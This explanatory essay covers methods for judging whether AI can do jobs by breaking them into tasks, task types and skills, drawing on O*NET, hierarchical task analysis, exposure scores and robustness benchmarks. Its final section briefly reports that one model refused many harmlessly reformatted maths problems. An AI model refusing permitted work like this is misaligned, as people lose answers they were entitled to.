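# Judging whether AI can do a job by breaking the job into tasks, task types and skills

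## What the method does and what it assumes

People often judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something in the real world, such as a job, by breaking it into tasks. They sort the tasks into types, name the skill each type requires, and check whether the system has those skills. Economists use versions of this method to estimate how much of the labour market AI could affect. Safety researchers use it to estimate whether a system could help someone do serious harm. People use the method mostly for practical reasons. There are many short tests of AI systems, but trying a system out on a whole job is slow and expensive. The method offers a way to reason from the short tests to jobs on which nobody has tried the system.

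To say that AI can do a job is to make a capability claim, a statement that an AI system can achieve some result in the world. The evidence is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A high score on a well-known benchmark doesn't settle the question, because a job mixes kinds of work that no single benchmark covers. Elliott, in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), compares four language tests. The first is a vocabulary test. In the second, the test-taker identifies which noun a tricky pronoun refers to. In the third, the test-taker reads a passage, reasons about it and writes an answer. The fourth is a work sample for manufacturing technicians, which lasts several hours and includes spoken discussions about building a module from technical drawings.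 All four involve language, but a perfect vocabulary score would be very weak evidence that the same system could get through the technicians' discussions.

A single score also hides which kinds of questions a system fails. Imagine a test of 100 customer-service questions, ten of which involve a case the shop's rules don't settle. A system that fails exactly those ten scores 90%, and so does one that fails ten at random, but a shop would want to treat the two very differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that ranking systems by one number is easy and gives people something to act on, but they add that understanding when and why a model fails often matters much more.

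### The four steps

In a post of 11 January 2025 on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, ryan b put the method in a compact form. The writer was tired of arguing about jobs and the economy by way of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person), a concept so large and so loaded with history that every conversation about it became expensive. The post proposes talking about what AI can do and leaving intelligence aside. To find out whether AI is capable of some result X, one should:

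1. break X down into the sequence of tasks it needs, or into several sequences;
2. identify the types of task among them;
3. identify the skills that go with those types;
4. compare those skills with a list of the skills AI has shown.

If every skill that X needs is on the list, then AI is capable of X.

The literature uses these terms loosely, so they need definitions. A task is a piece of work with a starting point and a result that someone can judge. Carro and colleagues define a task more formally as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. For a refund, the inputs are the customer's message and the shop's records, and the outputs are the actions the clerk might take. A decomposition is the list of tasks needed to produce a result, with their order and dependencies.

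A task type is a group of tasks that people treat as alike, so that success on some counts as evidence about the rest. A skill is whatever lets a person or a system do well across a task type. The LessWrong post distinguishes having a skill from merely passing a test, using the example of a student who does well in an introductory algebra course by memorising its problems, then stumbles when later problems use a and b in place of x and y. The definition doesn't specify how a skill works internally, so a machine may have the same skill as a person but exercise it by quite different means. "Capability" is the most confusing of these terms, because Elliott uses it for the separate components of a performance, which are skills as defined here, whereas a capability claim is about the finished result.

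### Job analysis and O*NET

The first three steps are much older than the AI systems people now apply them to. In job analysis, personnel departments and industrial psychologists record what people in an occupation do and what the work requires of them, so that employers can recruit, train and grade staff. Labour economists later built task-based models on the same idea. In these models, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine takes over some of them and leaves others to people.

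In the United States the standard source for such bundles is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a government database of occupations. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the labour department no longer maintains, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015). The current taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, and the programme collects data for 923 according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Release 31.0, of August 2026, contains 18,838 task statements according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, or about twenty for each of those 923 occupations. Each statement belongs to one occupation and may be labelled "core" or "supplemental". Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency.

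Besides tasks, the database describes work activities at three levels of detail. O*NET publishes tables that link individual tasks to the most detailed activities, and others that link skills and abilities to activities. (What the database calls an ability is also a skill in the sense used above.) Analysts rate how much each occupation calls for each skill. In May 2026, O*NET reorganized the database under the headings Worker, Job and Market (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). The database now divides skills into software, essential and transferable skills (O*NET, *Data Dictionary*, 2026).

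Anyone applying the four-step procedure can therefore find much of the first three steps already done: tasks, groupings of tasks, and links from the groupings to skills. But the task file doesn't record the order in which tasks happen or which tasks depend on others. The ratings describe human work, for purposes such as career guidance and workforce planning, and don't measure any AI system. The contents also become outdated, because they come largely from surveys that take years to cover every occupation. *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) gives the limits of survey measurement and the frequency of the data as reasons for building comparable information from job advertisements.

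The fourth step, the comparison with machines, is newer. Elliott describes an OECD project to make this comparison systematically, which was under way by October 2020. The plan was to measure what AI can do, compare the results with human skills, and then work through scenarios in which AI takes on tasks in different occupations. The plan deliberately put measurement first. Elliott saw value in other research that had gone straight to AI's effects on work, but wanted a firmer foundation.

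### A worked example

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on a kettle she bought online and no longer wants. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. She paid 33 days ago, but the kettle took five days to arrive, and the policy does not specify whether the 30 days start at payment or delivery. A clerk handles her request in seven steps.

| Task | Type | Skill |
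|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Interpreting a customer's message | Working out what a person wants from informal writing |
| Find the order | Looking up a record | Searching a database with partial details |
| Check the policy | Applying a written rule to a case | Matching facts against stated conditions |
| Judge the case the policy leaves open | Deciding where the rules run out | Weighing the purpose of a rule, fairness and cost |
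| Issue the refund | Carrying out a transaction | Operating payment software accurately |
| Write the reply | Writing to a customer | Explaining a decision clearly and tactfully |
| Record the reason | Writing a note for the file | Summarising a decision so that a colleague can follow it |

Only some of the rows have to be in sequence. The clerk has to find the dates on the order before applying the 30-day rule, but could write the file note before or after the reply. The fourth task is needed only because the policy doesn't cover this case. Usually the clerk would go straight from the third task to the fifth.

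The middle column involves choices too. Someone else might group the last two tasks under one type, "writing", and look for a single skill. The list of required skills would then be shorter and easier for a system to satisfy, although the clerk's work would be the same.

Once the table is filled in, the assessor looks for evidence that AI has each skill in the right-hand column. If the evidence shows all seven, the assessor concludes that AI can handle this refund. A claim about the clerk's whole job would need many more tables, because the job also includes serving customers, dealing with stock and whatever else the shop needs that day.

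### Whose skills are on the list?

The LessWrong post compares the required skills with those of the General Capability Machine, an imaginary composite that can do anything any existing AI can do. The machine gains a skill when a new system masters a type of task that no earlier system could do. The question of how fast AGI is approaching then becomes the more tractable question of how fast the machine is gaining skills.

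Treating the skills of all AI systems as belonging to one General Capability Machine is a sensible simplification for discussing the state of the technology, because nobody has to keep track of each model's strengths. But it can give the wrong answer about a particular job. Suppose one AI system is reliable at reading requests, finding orders, applying written rules, issuing payments and writing file notes, but makes poor decisions in open cases and writes curt replies. A second system makes good decisions in those cases and writes good replies, but cannot operate the payment software. Between them they have all seven skills, so the General Capability Machine has them too, and the result of the procedure is that AI can handle the refund, even though neither system can.

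Let *S* be the set of skills that the refund needs, and let *H(a)* be the set of skills that system *a* has. The composite passes if every skill in *S* belongs to *H(a)* for at least one system *a*, which can be a different system for each skill. A shop that wants to buy one system needs a single *a* whose *H(a)* contains all of *S*. The composite passes whenever such a system exists, but it can also pass when none does.

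If the shop bought both systems and connected them, something would still have to identify the cases the policy leaves open, transfer all the facts, and return the decision in a form the payment software can use. The seven rows include none of that work. The connected pair would also be a new system with no track record yet.

Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators should identify the individual system a capability claim is about, instead of pooling systems. Evaluators should give its name and version, its architecture and parameters where possible, and whether it is a general model or one that somebody has adapted further. They should also report the test conditions, including the tools the system could use, its settings and its computation budget. These details matter for the refund, since the same model might succeed with access to the payment software and fail without it. The General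 Capability Machine has no version number or settings, so a positive answer from it means only that, for each skill on the list, at least one AI system has shown it. A negative answer is more informative, because a skill missing from the pool is one that no system has yet shown in any test that people have run.

### Four assumptions

Even if one identified system has all seven skills, we can't conclude that it can handle the refund unless four other things are true.

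To conclude that AI can do a job, the list of tasks has to be complete. The table leaves out checking that the person asking for the refund bought the kettle, so a system could be excellent at all seven listed tasks and still pay refunds to strangers. To conclude that AI cannot do the job because it lacks, say, the fourth skill, the listed tasks have to be necessary. A comment in *All of ryan_b's Comments + Replies* explains that a job description may include unnecessary tasks because companies create roles expecting people to fill them, and the shape of a role reflects the organisation's habits more than the underlying need. For example, a shop that decided to refund every small purchase without argument would have no open cases to judge among those purchases, and a system without judgement could handle those refunds well.

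The tasks within each type also have to be similar enough that success on some is good evidence about the others. If a system settles the question of the delivery date sensibly, an assessor using the method infers that it can also cope with a lost receipt or a gift that the recipient wants to return. Elliott points out that all tests only sample what they are meant to measure, and their users assume that the sample is informative about the rest. He adds that assumptions that hold for people may not hold for AI, because the two have different cognitive capacities. An assessor may therefore have to test AI for common sense, which employers rarely test for when they interview clerks.

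The method also assumes that somebody has measured the skills. A benchmark has to measure the skill that the row of the table requires, at the level of difficulty the shop's cases reach, and a shared label such as "judgement" doesn't guarantee that. The four-step procedure treats a skill as either on the list or off it, but tests produce scores, so someone must decide what score counts as having the skill. The right cut-off is presumably different for writing file notes and for sending money.

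Finally, the method assumes that a system that succeeds on the parts will succeed on the whole. Elliott, drawing on work by Avrin, notes that an AI system may fail at a task because one of the skills it needs is too weak or because the skills do not work together. In the refund example, a clerk who opens the wrong order at the second step can do the other six steps correctly and still refund the wrong purchase. Testing the rows separately would miss this error because each test would start from correct inputs. The system also wouldn't have to decide what to do next, since whoever wrote the table had already decided that. Only an end-to-end test, in which the system must produce the whole result and nobody supplies the intermediate steps, checks this assumption directly.

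## Listing the tasks a job needs, in order

To break a job into tasks, an assessor has to find out what people do, decide how finely to divide the work, and record which tasks depend on others. Psychologists and engineers who study people at work have had a procedure for this since the 1960s. They designed it for human workers, and some of its rules give different results when the worker is an AI system.

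### Hierarchical task analysis

Annett, Duncan and their colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies recorded physical movements, but an operator who supervises a chemical process does much of the work by thinking. Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the analyst starts from the goal of the work, whereas earlier methods started from a list of activities. A goal is a state that someone can check. In the refund example, the goal might be that the customer has the money the policy entitles her to and the file records why. "Issue the refund" is an action rather than a goal, because a clerk can do it correctly and still pay the wrong person.

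The analyst then splits the goal into sub-goals, and splits those again. Each resulting unit is called an operation and has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows the worker the goal has been reached. For "find the order", the input is the customer's name and a rough date, the action is a search, and the feedback is that the item and price on the screen match the customer's message. A clerk who checks the feedback will notice if she has opened the wrong order. The operations under each sub-goal shouldn't overlap, and together they should cover everything it requires.

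A further rule, the plan, sets when each operation happens. A plan can put operations in a fixed sequence, make the choice between them depend on the circumstances, or require two at once. The plan for the refund would be to do tasks 1, 2 and 3 in order; if the policy doesn't settle the case, do 4; if the answer is yes, do 5; then do 6 and 7 in either order. Writing this out reveals a case missing from the seven-row table, in which the shop refuses the refund.

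Annett reproduces Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which has five operations at the top level. Three make up the ordinary shift: setting up the till, dealing with customers' purchases, and closing the till. The cashier does the other two only when needed, cleaning the conveyor after a spillage and calling the supervisor when there is a problem. At a lower level, the analysis divides entering a price into five operations, and the cashier chooses among them based on whether the goods are loose, whether they lack a bar code, and whether the code scans.

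An analyst could keep splitting tasks indefinitely, so they need a rule for stopping. Annett and Duncan's rule, from 1967, is to stop when *p* × *c* is acceptably low, where *p* is the probability that someone fails at the operation and *c* is the cost of the failure. Suppose clerks open the wrong order once in 200 refunds and each mistake costs the shop £40. The expected loss is 20p a refund, which may justify a closer look at how clerks search. If they also make a typing error in one file note in ten, at a cost of 1p each time, the expected loss is a tenth of a penny a note, which is probably too little to justify analysing how they type. Analysts often have to estimate both numbers, but the rule still puts the detail where failures matter. The fixed levels that armies and other large organisations favour (job, task, sub-task) give too much detail in some places and too little in others.

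The value of *p* depends on who does the work. Annett notes that a training course for complete novices may need far more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. An AI system may fail at something that no clerk gets wrong, such as noticing that two messages come from the same customer. If the analyst stopped dividing tasks at the point where trained clerks are reliable, that operation would be left inside a larger one, and an assessor working from the list wouldn't think to test it. The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, describes the method as dealing with existing tasks, not making predictions.

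Doing the analysis well is also harder than it looks. Annett describes an experiment in which Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught students the main features of the method and asked them to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea. The students did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and better training helped but did not solve the problem. In a survey of task analyses in the defence industry, only half specified a stopping rule. Annett considers an empirical test of the analyst's conclusions the real proof of validity, but says practitioners rarely if ever report one.

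### How O*NET collects its task statements

Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O*NET instead of analysing jobs themselves. For its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, analysts observed and interviewed workers and described each occupation using a standard protocol, according to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010). Critics said the descriptions were too specific to each occupation to give a common language for comparing jobs. O*NET's analysts write and revise task statements mainly from internet sources, which O*NET considers quicker and cheaper than surveying workers.

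The programme next surveys workers, sampling workplaces and then workers within them. For small, scattered occupations, it uses occupation experts (O*NET, 2015). In one survey design that O*NET submitted for government approval, each worker completes one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context, and all three include a list of tasks specific to the occupation. Workers can write in tasks missing from the list. Trained analysts review the suggestions, and software now does some of this work, according to *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the ONET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025). Tasks that pass review go into later surveys for other workers to rate.

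One of those ratings, relevance, is the share of workers who report the task as part of their job. In release 29.0, O*NET raised the minimum relevance for keeping a task statement from 10% to 25%. The change affected the 80 occupations with new ratings in that release and 466 statements in another 228 occupations. The list therefore leaves out a task that one worker in five performs, even if every employer needs someone to do it. This is reasonable in a description of the typical worker, but someone asking whether a machine could do everything that employers need from an occupation would want to include those tasks.

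The surveys are also slow. O*NET updated task ratings for 78 to 100 occupations in each of releases 26.0, 27.0, 28.0, 29.0 and 30.0. With one such release a year, a full round of the 923 occupations takes about eleven years. Fewer workplaces and workers now respond, and in its 2024 request for clearance O*NET enlarged its samples and its use of experts to compensate. Its file of additions and revisions still labels a statement about employee safety training "new", though O*NET dates the statement to July 2011. The programme can move faster on a particular technology. For release 29.3, AI and subject experts together identified tasks involving drones for 55 occupations.

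### Two attempts at finer lists

Even a recent task statement may be too broad to test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, wanted to know how close AI is to doing AI research, and the nearest occupation it could find in O*NET was "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Epoch AI's *Toward an ONET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the first of that occupation's fifteen tasks, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. An assessor couldn't say what would count as passing a test of this task, because fixing a printer and designing a new training method would both qualify.

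In June 2026 Epoch AI published a first version of its own task list, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming. It groups over sixty tasks into six categories that follow the cycle of research, each with inputs and outputs. The fourth category, "Run", might start with a benchmark and the software around it and end with a set of results. Its tasks fall under monitoring runs in progress, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the public-facing service stable. Epoch AI considered arranging the list by the stages of building a model, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

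Epoch AI splits a task if AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also went into more detail where the work calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about such tasks. The splitting rule suits the question better than *p* × *c* does, since it is based on differences in what machines can do. It is also hard to apply, because the analyst needs some idea of what will be hard for AI before knowing which tasks to list.

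Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
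| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the institute's own judgements, and it calls them quite subjective. It suggests that others replace them with better measures, such as AI companies' internal benchmarks. The scale still separates a system that helps with a task from one that completes it.

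O*NET's task statements are broad, and no team could rewrite them by hand for the whole economy. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, therefore had a language model split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, three to six per task, and assign each subtask a share of the task's time. For example, the tax preparer's task of preparing tax returns, or helping to prepare them, involves gathering and reviewing documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, communicating with the client and authorising the return for submission.

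Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask for each of four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents. They estimated how much of the time AI could save, whether AI could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement. Averaging over the subtasks by time gives three numbers between 0 and 100 for each task: *A* for time saved, *B* for completion and *C* for human advantage. The exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, is

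*E* = (*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)) / 3.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI could save half the time spent on the tax return, so *A* is 50. It could complete the computing and the data entry, which take 40% of the time, so *B* is 40. People keep an advantage in dealing with the client and authorising the return, which take 20%, so *C* is 20. The score is then (50 + 40 + 80) / 3, or about 57. Time shares are a natural way to estimate labour saved, but a poor guide to whether the work gets finished. If authorising the return takes 5% of the time, AI's inability to do it lowers *B* by only five points, although the return can't go in without it.

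The average score across occupations rose from about 12 at the first stage to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. Scores rose most for computer programmers, by 65 points, and least for physical work such as dishwashing and roofing. Dominski and colleagues had models rate written descriptions; they didn't have AI attempt the subtasks. The three raters ranked tasks in much the same order (correlations between pairs were 0.87 to 0.91) but gave considerably different scores.

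Splitting tasks into subtasks changed the scores more than the ranking. When Dominski and colleagues had tasks scored whole, the scores were lower and coarser, but the ranking was similar, and the scores correlated only slightly less well with workers' reported use of AI. Across 141 occupations, the rise in their subtask-based score from the first stage to the last has a correlation of 0.71 with reported use, compared with 0.73 for an older measure by Eloundou and colleagues. O*NET's broad statements therefore seem to work nearly as well as subtasks for deciding which occupations AI affects more than others. But deciding whether AI can do a given job requires the level of the score, which depends on both the rater and how the tasks are split.

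The study also compared the scores with American employment between early 2023 and the first half of 2026. Overall employment didn't fall detectably in occupations whose exposure rose more, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation (about 12 points) of the rise in exposure. That decline was mostly among workers without a college degree and in office and customer-service work. Unemployment among young people who had held such jobs didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers rather than laying off more staff. Dominski and colleagues don't claim to have identified the effect of AI. O*NET recorded the tasks before generative AI arrived, which helps their comparison because the list can't reflect changes that AI caused. The list's age would be a drawback for anyone who wanted to know what the jobs consist of now.

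### Missing work and alternative sequences

A model that splits 19,281 task statements can only divide up the work those statements describe. Coordination is easy to miss because it often has no separate product. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model, which makes a neat test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear measure of success.

Workers can also leave things out because they don't know they do them. In one case Annett observed, even skilled operators weren't clear which cues they used to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that the operator was relying on the sound of the machinery, not the look of the product. No questionnaire would have revealed this. A machine with an excellent camera but no microphone might have matched the written description of the task and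 still failed at it.

Analysts can catch more of this if they look for it deliberately. Annett and colleagues analysed the team that hunts submarines from a warship's operations room, and noted the teamwork each operation needed. To check whether a sonar contact is only a known rock or wreck, the sonar operator passes on the position, a senior officer calls for a chart check, and others plot the position, look at the radar, search by eye and report back. A task list with only the entry "check the chart" would have left out nearly all of this teamwork. But this kind of analysis takes experts' time, and searching the internet or prompting a language model is not much of a substitute.

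A complete list may still describe only one way of getting the result. Annett notes that workers with the same overall purpose sometimes have different plans, which may imply different sub-goals. The refund clerk, for example, could settle the matter by phoning the customer instead of writing a reply. Let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the sets of skills that different sequences need, and let *H(a)* again be the skills of system *a*. If the method's other assumptions hold, the system can produce the result when *H(a)* contains any one of these sets. To show that it can't, an assessor has to establish that the system lacks at least one skill from every set, including the sets for sequences nobody has thought of.

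### Describing the human route

All of these lists are based on what people do, and AI may not need to do the same things. Epoch AI notes this problem with its own list. Human researchers write memos to summarise key takeaways for one another, but AI systems might communicate in other ways. A low rating on memo-writing would then make AI research look further from automation than it was. Epoch AI adds that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list based on human workflows would then miss what mattered.

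Automation researchers have argued about a related difficulty for decades. "Who does what" lists go back to Fitts in 1951, and were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). Designers use them to assign each function to whichever side does it better. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this approach because it assumes that a machine can take over one item while the others stay the same, whereas automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

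New cockpit automation in airliners brought economic and safety benefits, but *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* describes how it also created new and sometimes surprising problems for crews. Suppose AI takes over the first five refund tasks in the shop and leaves the clerk the reply and the file note. She used to write both with the case fresh in her mind. Now she has to read up on a decision she didn't make, judge whether it was right, and explain it to the customer. The two tasks are still on the list but have become harder, and checking the AI's decision is a new task.

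This argument is strongest against calculations that assume a person's work shrinks by five-sevenths when AI does five of seven tasks. It is weaker against a claim that AI can handle the refund alone, because no clerk remains whose work could change, though other people in the shop may still have to adapt. Epoch AI's scale partly accounts for this argument, because ratings from 2 to 4 describe a person who reviews, directs or approves. But whoever lists the tasks still has to add that supervision as a separate task.

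Annett's insistence on goals partly answers the objection about human routes. Some designers stop a hierarchical analysis before the level that would commit them to particular equipment. Under that approach, "write a memo summarising the results" would become "whoever chooses the next experiment knows the results", which a person might achieve with a memo and an AI system with a shared file. An assessor could test whether the system achieves that goal, regardless of how. This answer fails if a future system doesn't need the sub-goal either.

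Epoch AI defends its list as useful even if it is incomplete or AI doesn't follow it. Forecasters already extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or scores on programming tasks, and a list helps them see which parts of the job a rising score covers. If a benchmark consists entirely of writing code for experiments, for example, a gain on it isn't direct evidence that AI can keep a large computer cluster running. A list of sixty tasks is useful for this purpose even if the job really has ninety. Forecasters still have to ask whether AI would need to do an untested task at all, and they can't conclude that a benchmark covers the whole job just because it tests every task on the list.

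## Sorting tasks into types

Even with a complete list of a job's tasks, an assessor can't test every case. A clerk may settle thousands of refund cases over a career, no two with quite the same facts, and an assessor can try an AI system on perhaps a few hundred. To conclude anything about the rest, the assessor has to treat the tested and untested cases as one type of task. Whether this is justified depends on how the assessor defines the type.

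### Four ways to group tasks

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, because they wanted to apply laboratory results to real jobs. In the late 1960s Edwin Fleishman led a project, with American military funding, to build a general classification of the tasks people perform. Fleishman and Quaintance (1984), in *Taxonomies of human performance*, later made a textbook of the subject. An early review for the project, Wheaton (1968), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, distinguishes four bases for grouping tasks:

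- what people do, meaning the activities an observer can record, such as reading a meter or typing;
- the functions required, meaning the processes that have to happen between the input and the response, such as scanning, interpreting, remembering and deciding;
- the abilities required, meaning lasting traits of the person;
- the features of the task itself, such as its goal, the information and instructions it comes with, and the form of the response.

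O*NET uses two of these bases, since its work activities describe what people do and its abilities describe the people. The choice of basis matters because it changes which tasks are grouped together. Here is one reasonable way to sort three of the clerk's refund tasks (checking the policy, judging the open case and writing the reply) on each basis.

| Basis | What the assessor notices | Resulting groups |
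|---|---|---|
| What people do | The clerk reads the screen to check and to judge, and types to reply | Check and judge; reply |
| Functions required | Checking is interpreting, judging is deciding, replying is composing | All three separate |
| Abilities required | Judging and replying both take a good sense of how the customer sees things | Judge and reply; check |
| Features of the task | The shop supplies a written policy and a template for replies, but nothing for open cases | Check and reply; judge |

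If a system writes good replies, this is evidence that it can judge open cases when tasks are grouped by abilities, and that it can check the policy when they are grouped by features. When tasks are grouped on either of the other two bases, it is evidence only about replies.

Wheaton found difficulties with all four. A complex task involves many activities, and it's unclear which to count. R. B. Miller, who drew up a list of functions, admitted that his definitions were ambiguous and hard to quantify. Researchers find abilities statistically, by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. Someone then has to decide what those tests have in common and name it, and other judges may struggle to apply the name to a new task. Tasks also have too many features to choose from. Biologists with a similar problem used 11,834 characteristics to distinguish 97 species of bee, and admitted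 that even this list was incomplete.

AI adds a further difficulty because activities, functions and abilities all describe the human worker. If people who are good at checking policies are usually good at judging open cases, a psychologist may attribute both to one ability, but the two needn't go together in AI systems. A task's features don't depend on who performs it, but an analyst may still pick features that have little to do with how hard the task is for a machine.

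Grouping tasks on which the system performed alike would let an assessor avoid guessing, but it wouldn't help predict performance on a new task, because the assessor couldn't place the task in a group until the system had attempted it. Wheaton quotes the psychologist Hackman's objection that anyone who wants to predict behaviour from tasks has to describe the tasks by something other than that behaviour.

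### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if a computer can do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They also separate manual tasks from analytic and interactive ones. They class record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and legal writing, managing people and driving a truck as non-routine. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive at non-routine analysis and communication.

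In the refund example, checking the 30-day rule is routine, while judging the open case and writing the reply are non-routine. This division made sense for conventional software, but a language model learns from examples of text, so nobody has to write down the rules for a tactful reply. Programming is largely non-routine by this definition, yet computer programmers had the largest rise in exposure of any occupation in the ratings by Dominski and colleagues. A division that predicts what one generation of machines can do may therefore not work for the next.

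### When a sample is evidence about the rest

Whichever basis the assessor chooses, a type is useful for the four-step method only if success on a random sample of its tasks predicts success on the rest. Suppose the assessor draws *n* open cases at random from those the shop receives, and the system handles all of them well. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 cases and 10% for 30. A single failure in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

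This rule doesn't hold if the mix of cases tested differs from the mix the system later handles. For example, a system might get every case involving a gift wrong and all other cases right. If the assessor samples 300 open cases in the summer, when one in 200 involves a gift, the system has a 22% chance of passing all 300, because the sample may contain no gifts. If it passes, the assessor concludes that it fails less than 1% of the time, which is correct for the summer, when the true rate is 0.5%. But in January, when one case in five involves a gift, it fails 20% of the time.

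More generally, let *r*ₖ be the system's failure rate on cases of kind *k*, let *w*ₖ be that kind's share of the test, and let *v*ₖ be its share of the cases in use. The test estimates the sum of *w*ₖ*r*ₖ over all kinds, whereas the shop's actual failure rate is the sum of *v*ₖ*r*ₖ. The two sums are equal if the test has the same mixture of kinds as the shop, or if the system fails equally often on every kind. Sampling from the shop's own cases gives the test roughly the right mixture, even if the type contains very different kinds of case. But someone else chose the tasks in a benchmark, usually without this shop in mind, so an assessor who relies on one needs the type to be uniform, meaning that the system fails about equally often on every kind of case in it.

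Narrower types are more likely to be uniform, but they need more tests. Wheaton points out that *n* yes-or-no attributes allow 2ⁿ classes, and that an analyst who keeps adding attributes will eventually have a single task in each class. Ten attributes allow 1,024 classes. If the assessor divides 300 tests evenly among 30 types, each type gets ten, and ten successes out of ten only show that the failure rate is below about 26%.

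### Problems that look alike to people

Researchers can check whether a type is uniform by altering a problem in a way people would consider unimportant, then seeing whether a system's accuracy changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and used each as a template for 50 versions with different names and numbers. The 25 language models they tested were consistently less accurate on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

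They also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about the price of six pencils might mention that two were blue. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that one such clause could reduce accuracy by up to 65%. It also describes other work in which reordering logically independent premises lowered accuracy on deductive problems by over 30%.

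McCoy and colleagues reported another early result in *Embers of Autoregression*. When models decoded text, their performance depended heavily on how probable the text was. A person decoding two messages in the same simple cipher follows the same steps for both, and would call decoding them the same type of task even if one message was an ordinary sentence and the other a string of unrelated words.

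Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign that the models couldn't truly reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and dispute this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their main objection is that fifty versions of one question share a template, so 5,000 answers are much weaker evidence than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions would be. (The 3/*n* rule assumes independent draws, so it calls for the same caution.) When they allowed each template to have its own difficulty, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and correcting for this removed the significance for four of the eight.

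The remaining failures had different causes. One small model, phi-2, did as well on the new versions as on the originals when it could write a short program to do the sums, which suggests that it was bad at arithmetic. Gemma-2b stopped losing accuracy when the prompt made it list the known quantities first, so it had probably been losing track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose failures had no better explanation than patterns learnt in training.

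This is a good argument against sweeping claims about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the task type is uniform. Długosz and colleagues don't count arithmetic errors as failures of reasoning, but a shop that wants a system to add up invoices would still care about them. If a model gets a question right with small numbers and wrong with large ones, "grade-school word problems" is not a uniform type for that model, whatever the cause. The retest also left out the irrelevant clauses, so it gives no reason to doubt the largest falls in accuracy. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters, however, and none was recent.

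In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They rewrote the problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, reversed the order of the words, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or alternated the words of two problems and asked for the answer to one. Each prompt explained the rule, so the model had to decode the problem and then solve it. A person with pen and paper could decode the problems easily, if slowly.

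GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the changes. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the rewritten prompts. The accuracy of the five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell much more, by up to 54% on average across the rewritings and by up to 100% on some of them. Part of this fall may come from a limit on answer length, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. Claude's refusals aren't evidence that it couldn't solve the problems, but a customer whose oddly formatted request was refused would still get no answer.

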